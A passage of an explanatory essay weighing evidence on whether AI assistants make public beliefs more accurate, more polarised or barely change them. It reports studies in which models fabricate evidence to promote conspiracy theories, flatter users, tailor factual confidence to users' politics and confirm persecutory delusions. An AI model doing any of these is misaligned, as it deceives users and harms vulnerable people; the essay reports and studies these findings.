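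According to the website Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says that his belief in it comes mostly from his own extensive use of assistants. Peter Van Ness relied on the same kind of evidence in 2004 when he predicted constructive debate online. Williams is an academic philosopher who compares an assistant's answers with other sources, which most users probably don't do. His essay is best read as a set of hypotheses, some of which others have tested.

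### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

Burn-Murdoch reported that every assistant he examined nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok moved them towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. However, his analysis did not involve real people.

James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, sets out the method in a critical article for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, which were themselves language models. He told half of them what to believe, using survey data, and left the other half without such instructions. The simulated users then discussed political subjects with the assistants. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the data as coming from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion $x'$ from the old opinion $x$ and the assistant's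 response $m$:

$$x' = 0.8x + 0.2m$$

Much of the result follows from this rule. Suppose the assistant's response is $m=c+bx$, where $x$ is the user's opinion and $b$ measures how closely the response tracks it. Two users who start a distance $d$ apart then finish $(0.8+0.2b)d$ apart. If everybody gets the same answer, $b$ is 0 and the gap shrinks by 20%. If $b$ is 0.5, it shrinks by 10%. An assistant that repeated each user's opinion back would leave the gap unchanged. The users move apart only if $b$ is above 1, which means that the assistant's answers differ more than the users' opinions do. Almost any assistant would therefore pass this test, and the chosen weight of 20% largely determines the size of the result.

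Burn-Murdoch justified the weight by citing a study in *Science*. The study involved nearly 77,000 real people in the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). But Rosen-Birch points out that researchers had instructed its models to persuade. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant about immigration usually gets a summary, and we have no good reason to assume that a summary changes people's views as much.

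The remaining finding is that the assistants' answers were less extreme than the opinions of many survey respondents. Burn-Murdoch also found that assistants almost never agreed with claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, while people who post on social media believe such claims more often than the public does. The finding about extremes depends on where the survey puts them. The blog From Arse to Elbow concluded, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, that the "far left" position in the data was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the apparent moderation consisted of moving ordinary Democrats towards the middle, which has little to do with evidence.

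### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo turned each description into a short statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it above the midpoint then had a three-round conversation with the model that lasted about eight minutes on average.

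In the treatment group, the researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. The comparison group discussed a neutral topic with the same model. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell by about 20% on average. Someone who started at 80 would typically have fallen to about 64, still more convinced than not. In the first study, 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The effects were large, at 1.15 SD in that study and 0.79 SD in the second. Belief had not significantly recovered when the researchers contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker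 rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

These figures come from the original manuscript, which had data problems. Phelan reports, in a summary for the journal's publisher, that Costello and colleagues told *Science* they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. *Science* issued an expression of concern. In September 2026 the team released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The average reduction was still about 20%, though the more detailed figures may have shifted a little. A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and most versions also reduced belief.

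The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that conspiracy believers ignore facts. It also supports Williams's point about personal questions, because the model could answer the exact evidence each believer had offered. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where ChatGPT is not normally instructed to talk users out of a belief. The paid participants had to finish the conversation, but a believer at home can stop after one irritating reply or ask for more evidence in favour of the theory.

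### Less extreme, but not necessarily more accurate

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether it matters how politely an AI argues against people's political views. In early 2025, 1,035 Americans rated their views on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine. Most then discussed the issue on which their views were most extreme with GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to argue against them. One version of the model was blunt, while a courteous version acknowledged the person's view and asked questions. A comparison group talked about firefighters.

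Both versions made people's positions less extreme, the blunt one by 0.28 SD and the courteous one by 0.27 SD. But courtesy made people feel warmer towards humans who disagreed with them. On a scale from cold to warm, people who had talked to the courteous version scored 0.23 SD higher than the comparison group and 0.55 SD higher than people who had talked to the blunt version.

This is some evidence against Williams's idea about status. If people resisted expert opinion because of condescension, the courteous version should have shifted their positions more than the blunt one. Williams could reply that even a blunt machine has no social rank to assert, so neither version did what people resent. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody in it argued with a human expert.

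Hruschka and Appel measured opinions only immediately after the chat. They also defined an extreme view by its distance from the midpoint of an 11-point scale, but the evidence does not always support the midpoint. They chose issues on which they thought compromise was reasonable, and warned against using such a chatbot when one side opposes basic democratic rights. On a question like whether vaccines cause autism, a chatbot that moved everyone towards the midpoint would make many people's beliefs less accurate.

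Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two trials with 811 and 838 Americans and found effects that lasted a month. The chatbots did about as well as people paid to persuade and as a fixed text. An assistant's advantage may therefore be mostly practical, since few people will look up a well-written argument against their own opinion, and no government could hire enough patient persuaders for everyone.

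### Better than what?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied whether assistants leave people better informed about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) first reports a survey of 2,499 British adults, conducted just after the July 2024 election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their voting choice.

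The researchers then asked 1,147 people to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person investigated two of the four topics, using either a web search without AI features or one of three assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral), and then rated the statements again. This research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, and the assistants did this about as well as search. In another trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to flatter or persuade made no detectable difference.

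The estimate behind "about as well" is imprecise. In the statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 units, and the estimated advantage of assistants over search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The data are therefore consistent with assistants teaching people anywhere from about a third less than search to half more. People using assistants were a little faster, taking 18 minutes for both topics compared with 20 for search.

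For the optimists, a tie with search is a mixed result. It counters the fear that made-up facts would misinform voters, at least for these topics and models. But it means that an assistant improves people's knowledge only when it replaces something worse than a search. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found the same pattern in two American samples. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Matthews describes assistants as a kind of super-Google. If he is right and people mostly use them in place of a search engine, then judging by these experiments, we should expect little change in the accuracy of people's beliefs. The gain would come from people who would otherwise have trusted a post in their feed or not checked at all, and none of the studies measured how many such people there are.

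An assistant can do better when its designers control the source material. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which answered questions from California's official guide to the November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it were less overconfident and gave better answers to in-depth questions than voters who had an ordinary digital version of the guide.

### Rebutting false claims

In July 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested newer products on harder material. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. The neutral question asked whether the event had happened, and the leading question assumed that it had. For example, one leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when it was Russia that had shelled it. They put all 30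 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

The assistants rebutted the false story about 75% of the time. To count as a rebuttal, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Some of the remaining answers were partly right. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, but noted in the sixth paragraph that there was no official confirmation.

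NPR also compared the assistants with ordinary search results, counting only complete failures. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story, so one good link was enough to pass, even if most users would never have clicked on it. The assistants still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them, although Google's summaries did much better than Bing's.

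With only 15 stories, the exact percentages could easily have been different. Google also objected that people rarely ask such questions. This is a reasonable objection to using 75% as an estimate of everyday accuracy, but a fact-checker is most useful for rare questions about new falsehoods.

Results like these can change quickly. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that, in earlier tests, the share of answers repeating false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The 2026 test used a different method, so it can't show whether assistants have improved since. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its trial. In one case, several assistants judged an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window to be real. Some assistants gave the right answer a few days later, often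 citing Full Fact, so their accuracy about new rumours depends partly on professional fact-checkers.

### Asking Grok to settle it

On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. The Argument lists some questions from one day. One user asked whether air-conditioning companies charge ten or twenty times what they pay for refrigerant (they do). Another asked whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030 (they were not).

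*Fact-check?* (2026) reports 1,555,275 fact-checking requests in English to Grok or a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. On 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers had also judged, Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers matched each other (59.3%).

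Grok therefore agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as another professional would have. This is a good result for the optimists, especially as Grok's users lean towards the party that trusts fact-checkers less. It reflects less well on fact-checking, because the professionals disagreed with one another on two posts in five, and so an assistant often has no shared expert view to pass on.

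Grok also reaches posts that other corrections miss. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write short corrections, and X publishes those that other volunteers rate as helpful. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts under which somebody had asked Grok a question and found that volunteers had written a note for only 4.9% of them.

But these exchanges may not change many beliefs. Grok's replies often reach only a small audience, and some users tag it to mock the person who posted. The studies measure who asks and how good the answers are, but not what people believe after reading them. Two people's beliefs converge if both accept Grok's verdict, but they may end up further apart than before if the one it rules against decides that Grok is biased.

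### The optimists' doubts

Matthews does not see the network television era as a golden age. In 1961 the head of CBS fired Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. The networks produced a shared picture of the country that for years left out a good deal. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) makes a similar point about Vietnam, where public trust in official sources helped the government fight a war based on lies.

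Williams has the same worry about experts. He accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", as Hvylya quotes him, and that assistants might reduce the diversity of views. The two problems make each other worse, because when experts are wrong, the correction usually starts with a few people who hold an unpopular view and need somebody to listen. From Arse to Elbow expects assistants to push such people to the margins without bringing everyone else closer together.

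Matthews worries most about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. He suspects that it becomes dangerous only for a minority of users, after long conversations, and that the threat of lawsuits is pushing companies to reduce it. But he admits that he doesn't know this, and that the problem may be more common than he thinks. He is guessing that $b$ in the equation above is small for most people.

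By contrast, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum and concluded that ChatGPT's release made liberals there more liberal and conservatives more conservative. People who comment on politics on Reddit are hardly typical, and they may use ChatGPT more to write arguments than to check facts. Still, the evidence comes from a real forum, where people could use the assistant however they liked.

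### What the case takes from the present

Each part of the optimists' case depends on conditions that may not last.

| Part of the case | Present users | Present products | Present scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people get similar answers | Few give an assistant much personal context | Companies train on similar text and tailor answers only a little | A few companies serve most users |
| Assistants rebut most false claims | People ask because they want to know | Assistants search the web and favour established sources | Publishers and fact-checkers still have readers to write for |
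| Conversation weakens false beliefs | Paid volunteers finish the conversation | Researchers told the model to argue against the belief | Friends and favourite politicians are not yet answering the assistant's arguments |
| People accept what assistants tell them | Many regard assistants as neutral | Answers are polite and mostly free of party slogans | Politicians gain little by attacking a source that few voters rely on |

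The entry about users who want to know is weaker than it looks, because many requests in political conversations are for practical help that doesn't test the user's beliefs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information-seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of requests in these conversations, and that much of this was practical, such as help with paperwork for public services.

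Publishers may also lose readers. The Argument cites a Pew study from March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the search results. If most readers skip the articles, rather than just a few, newspapers may produce less reporting for assistants to draw on.

Trust could change in a similar way. In the British survey, 62% of people who had used chatbots for political information thought the chatbots were politically neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. It was less persuasive to those who had been led to see it as politically biased. Politicians gain more from calling assistants biased as voters rely on them more.

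## The case that AI assistants will distort belief

Pessimists usually compare AI assistants with social media, which people also once had high hopes for, while optimists compare them with network television. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*, list five traits of social media that they expect AI to repeat. Advertising pays for the service, so companies compete for attention, and surveillance helps them target the ads. Virality carries false and infuriating posts to millions. Lock-in makes it hard to leave a platform, and monopolization leaves users with few alternatives.

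Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, worry about who will exploit these traits in a conversation, and for what, though they do not think the traits are bad in themselves. Many people have learned to scroll past the ads in search results, but they can't easily tell whether an assistant recommends a product because it is good or because the product's maker paid. An assistant that knows someone's habits and history would also be hard to give up, especially for a user who thinks of it as a friend.

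Some of this has already happened. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in early 2026, according to Brady and Finkel in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They expect the pursuit of attention to make assistants more flattering even if no advertiser influences an answer. Virality applies less to assistants, because a platform can push one post to millions of people, while an assistant's answer usually reaches one person and spreads only if that person repeats it. When Schneier and Sanders wrote about virality, they were thinking mainly of people who use AI to fill social media with posts and fake accounts.

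The five traits explain why a company might let its assistant mislead people, but not how a conversation would mislead them. Pessimists claim that assistants can persuade people of falsehoods, that they confirm what users already think, and that they draw some users into delusion. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. For example, the experiments on persuasion provide little evidence about flattery, because an assistant that changes people's minds is not confirming their opinions.

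### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Some of the researchers who used GPT-4 Turbo to weaken conspiracy beliefs in 2024 have since tested whether a model can strengthen them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

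The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. These two effects did not differ significantly in size. In the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points and rose by 11.9. The safeguards made little difference because the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers told it to.

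One participant started out 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o made up evidence for the claim, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. The researchers then revealed the deception, and the model rebutted its own false claims in another conversation, after which the participant's confidence was 10%. This was an extreme case, but the average participant in the first experiment also ended about 6 points below their starting belief after the correction.

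People did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than other participants rated the arguments against one. (An analysis of all four experiments together, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, gave the better ratings to the model that argued against the theories, so this may not be a general pattern.)

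In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, and often argued against it while setting out the facts. In the others, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion, and a fact-checker who examined each claim would find little to correct.

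The fourth experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Capable models therefore don't have to follow instructions to mislead people, but three of the four companies had not prevented theirs from doing so.

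Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post before and after the conversation and say whether they would share it. When the model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, the proportion rose by only about 9 points, and that increase was statistically uncertain. People may be reluctant to publicly repeat a claim they have only just started to believe. If so, private conversations with a dishonest assistant would do less damage to public debate than the changes in belief suggest.

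Optimists can fairly cite the accuracy instruction and the corrections, but the researchers admitted the deception and corrected it within minutes. An ordinary user would get no such warning. Because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, they also could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### Persuading voters

Two large studies of political persuasion appeared in December 2025. Burn-Murdoch relied on one of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, for his simulation. In that study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade people of a particular position, and varied the method.

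A conversation moved people's opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

In these experiments, using personal information about people added less than half a point to a model's persuasive effect, although many people fear that assistants will persuade them by exploiting such information. The amount of information the model presented mattered more, and each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

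That instruction also made some models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. Yet the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims. A campaign that cared only about votes would have no reason to lie, but it would also have little reason to make sure its claims were accurate.

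The other study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, concerned real elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect was roughly four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

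*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the chatbots' persuasive effect on voters remained after a month. It also notes that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts.

Optimists have several replies. A person who moves four points on a scale usually doesn't change their vote. Participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would put up with long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a survey. Moving towards Harris or Trump is not in itself a mistake. A chatbot that mostly moves opponents may leave the two sides closer together, and the effects of opposing campaigns might also cancel out.

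Brady and Finkel object that the optimists' best experiments used chatbots that researchers had designed to challenge people. The same objection applies to the pessimists' best experiments on persuasion. The persuasion results are good evidence of what a campaign or government could do with a model, but much weaker evidence of what ordinary assistants do.

A company cannot remove the threat of deliberate misuse by making its own assistant honest. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and had it choose among several possible replies using a system trained to predict which would be most persuasive. The model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with similar skills could do the same and leave out the instruction to be accurate.

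### Agreeing with the user

Most users will never talk to a model instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, but many will talk to one that agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. The researchers then had 2,405 people discuss personal conflicts with AI. A single sycophantic conversation made people more certain that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

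Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would return to it, according to an earlier version of the paper (2025). The effect on participants' belief that they were right was stronger among those who already viewed AI favourably.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political views in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic version because it validated them, but their opinions became more extreme because it gave them one-sided facts. An assistant that never complimented users but listed only the evidence on their side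 could therefore have much the same effect on belief.

Participants also regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. This complicates the optimists' hope that people will accept what assistants tell them because the assistants seem neutral. Some of the British users who called chatbots politically neutral may have thought so because the chatbots agreed with them.

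An assistant can also mislead people without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. People tend to look for examples that fit their first guess, even though they would learn more from one that might disprove it. Batista and Griffiths found evidence that AI can make this habit worse. If someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up" and the real rule is "any numbers going up", an assistant that offers only even examples can give examples that all fit the real rule, and the person will never find the mistake.

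Most of these experiments covered only a single session. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report a three-week study in which sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder. They studied close relationships, not politics, but if the same effect occurred in political discussion, people might spend less time with anyone who would contradict them.

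### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

The optimists' best reply is a test of whether ordinary sycophancy makes people's decisions diverge. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before making a final decision, while others decided straight away.

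The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it gave supported the person's initial leaning, and it was more agreeable than critical in every task. Even so, people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than they would have without it. The effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and the chatbot clearly pushed people apart in only one.

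The other 38% of the arguments may explain this, because someone who already has several reasons for a choice gains little from one more, but may never have thought of the main reason against it. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 SD in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann then tried a version instructed to be more sycophantic. This version brought people together less, so sycophancy mattered, but it still did not push them further apart than having no chatbot.

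Before the results were published, 249 researchers predicted them, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart. Their mistake suggests that experts' intuitions about sycophancy are a poor guide to its effects, though the pessimists may still be right about other subjects.

Part of the disagreement with the earlier experiments comes from the choice of comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite, so the difference between them does not show whether people would have been better off without AI. They also report that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and only the models given special instructions sometimes changed them.

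Even so, most of the 30 tasks were unfamiliar puzzles or small decisions about money. People had probably not spent years defending their answers, as many have on immigration or abortion. The chatbot also raised people's confidence by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. That increase is reasonable where the chatbot made them more accurate, but on tasks with no correct answer, we can't tell from the study whether it was justified.

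Users' preferences are also a little reassuring. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred flattery to disagreement, but both results can be true if ordinary assistants already flatter users about as much as users want. Companies would then gain little by making assistants more sycophantic, but might lose users by making them much less so.

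### Different answers for different politics

If assistants adapt to each user's politics, they may not give the public a common picture of the facts. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChatGPT and Grok in January and February 2026. A DeepSeek model simulated the users by playing five political characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each character spoke in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The characters discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology.

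The assistants recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims, depending on who seemed to be asking. In 60% to 90% of conversations, they moved towards endorsing the user's original view. This shift was strongest for extreme and confrontational characters, and some answers even encouraged them to act on their views.

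This result directly challenges Matthews's claim that assistants behave in roughly the same way for everyone. It rests on far more conversations than his one example, since the audit ran each combination of character and tone 100 times. The result is also consistent with an MIT audit of 16 million answers about the 2024 election. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers found models "can be sensitive to steering", and that one of them, Sarah Cen, suggested assistants start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there.

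But Bisbee and colleagues told their simulated users to try to convert the assistant, and to end the conversation once they had succeeded or decided they never would. Few real users behave like this. The 60% to 90% figure also does not distinguish flattery from justified agreement. The mainstream liberal character believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, and an assistant that agreed was correct. It is harder to justify expressing different levels of confidence in the same claim to different users, because the evidence for a claim does not depend on who asks.

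Optimists can also point out that Burn-Murdoch's simulated users received moderate answers from the same two companies' assistants. That result is compatible with the audit, which suggests that $b$, the degree to which an assistant's answer tracks the user's opinion, is above 0, and perhaps well above 0 for stubborn users. The audit does not show that $b$ is above 1, the level beyond which assistants would push people apart under his updating rule. But it suggests that assistants would bring people together less than if they gave everyone the same answer.

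### Delusion

The most alarming reports concern people who come to believe, over long conversations, that they are prophets or the victims of a vast conspiracy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available estimate of how often something like this happens. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading users' messages themselves.

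About one in 1,300 of the conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About one in 2,100 showed signs that this had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief. In the worst groups of conversations, Claude treated coincidences and technical faults as proof that someone was persecuting the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Agreeing with the user was a more common cause of distortion than inventing facts.

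Although these percentages are small, Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so training an assistant on such ratings could make the problem worse.

The estimate has errors in both directions. The study probably missed cases, because many users would never mention that they had acted on a false belief. But the severe category included fabricated information as well as delusions, and the software could mislabel conversations. Severe cases were so rare that wrongly labelling one ordinary conversation in every 1,300 as severe would produce the whole figure.

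The study counted conversations rather than people. A small number of vulnerable people probably account for many of the severe cases. If the risk were instead the same in every conversation, someone who had five a day would expect more than one severe case a year. We would need to follow individual users to find out how many people are affected, and how badly.

### How agreement can turn into certainty

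Users may not need to be ill or gullible for this to happen. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief. A simpler example shows how repeated agreement adds up. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that they have found a secret pattern in stock prices, and asks an assistant ten times for its opinion. They assume that each reply is independent and has a 60% chance of supporting the idea if it is true, but only a 40% chance if it is false. Each supportive reply then multiplies the odds by 1.5. After ten of them,

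$$\text{odds}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 1.5^{10}\approx 6.4$$

so the user is now about 86% confident. The calculation is correct, but the assumption is wrong. If the assistant would have agreed anyway, its replies contain no information, and the user should still be at 10%. The user's mistake is to treat a flatterer as an impartial judge, much as Rathje and colleagues' participants did.

Evidence that this happens to real people is thinner. *Technological folie à deux* shows paranoia growing in conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user who begins by worrying about a missed lunch invitation. This shows that two language models can drive each other towards paranoia, but real users may have friends to consult and reasons to log off. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, cites research in which conversations were longer when chatbots endorsed delusions. The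 endorsement may have kept people talking, but people with stronger delusions may also have talked for longer and drawn more endorsement.

Case reports can show what an assistant wrote to someone who was becoming ill, and whether it encouraged them, but not how common such cases are or whether the person would have become ill without the assistant. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Suppose two in every 10,000 adults develop a psychotic illness for the first time each year. About 180,000 of those users would then become ill within a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have discussed their delusions with it, so reports of such conversations would be common whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the illness.

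Optimists can reply, as Matthews does, that only a minority of users are at risk. This is probably right as far as average public belief is concerned, but it is a poor answer to the families of the people affected. Rarity alone also does not show that assistants are harmless to vulnerable people. Testing that would require comparing similar vulnerable people with and without an assistant, and neither case reports nor Anthropic's study allows that comparison.

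### Instructions, versions and users

Much of the pessimists' evidence comes from studies in which researchers told the models to promote conspiracy theories, win political arguments or flatter people more than usual. Ordinary assistants do not have such instructions. The main exceptions are Cheng and colleagues' comparison of 11 models with human advisers, the pandering audit and the Anthropic study. The audit used ordinary assistants, but its simulated users had unusual instructions. In the Anthropic study, neither the assistants nor the users had special instructions, so its low rates are better evidence about everyday use than the larger effects in the experiments.

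Most of the persuasion results also come from models that companies have since replaced. GPT-4o was the only model in three of the four conspiracy experiments, and the *Science* study ended in May 2025. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories more effectively than GPT-4o had, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models and found no steady increase in sycophancy over time.

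The participants were unusual too. The conspiracy experiments recruited people who were undecided about a theory, who were probably easier to persuade than firm believers or sceptics. The audit's largest effects came from extreme and quarrelsome characters. Claude's users are not typical either, since about 40% of the conversations in Anthropic's study were about software, where such problems were rare. Among the conversations that users rated, the proportion with moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to rise during 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started giving ratings.

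Later users may not be easier to mislead. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the model argued, but frequent users of AI changed theirs less. As assistants spread, people may trust them more but also see more of their mistakes.

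## The case that the effects will be small

Sceptics doubt that a new medium can change what large numbers of people believe, which optimists and pessimists about AI assistants both assume. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) had little effect on recent elections in democracies and is unlikely to have much effect on future ones. They also call the benefits of AI for democracy "very speculative".

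### Supply, demand and attention

A common fear about AI and elections is that voters will meet more false content because AI makes it cheap to produce. Simon and Altay point out that extra false content harms an election only if AI helps liars more than honest people, voters see the content, and it persuades them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the other two.

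AI does not give voters more time or attention, so each new fake has to compete with entertainment, news and many campaign messages. False content was also easy to make before AI, since anyone can put a misleading caption on a real photograph. More of it would matter only if people wanted more falsehoods than they could already find, and research that Simon and Altay cite suggests they don't. In that research, most people see little false or inflammatory content online, and a small, motivated minority who look for it see most of it.

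They argue similarly that a video's source matters more than its quality. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. Using AI to improve the picture doesn't improve the reputation of whoever posts it.

This argument works better for social media feeds than for assistants. A fake video has to get the attention of a voter who didn't ask for it, but someone who asks an assistant a question is already paying attention. Simon and Altay reply that an assistant's errors are much like those people hear from friends and relatives, which rarely change anyone's politics. But friends make different mistakes from one another, while a popular assistant can repeat the same mistake to millions of people.

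### How hard people are to persuade

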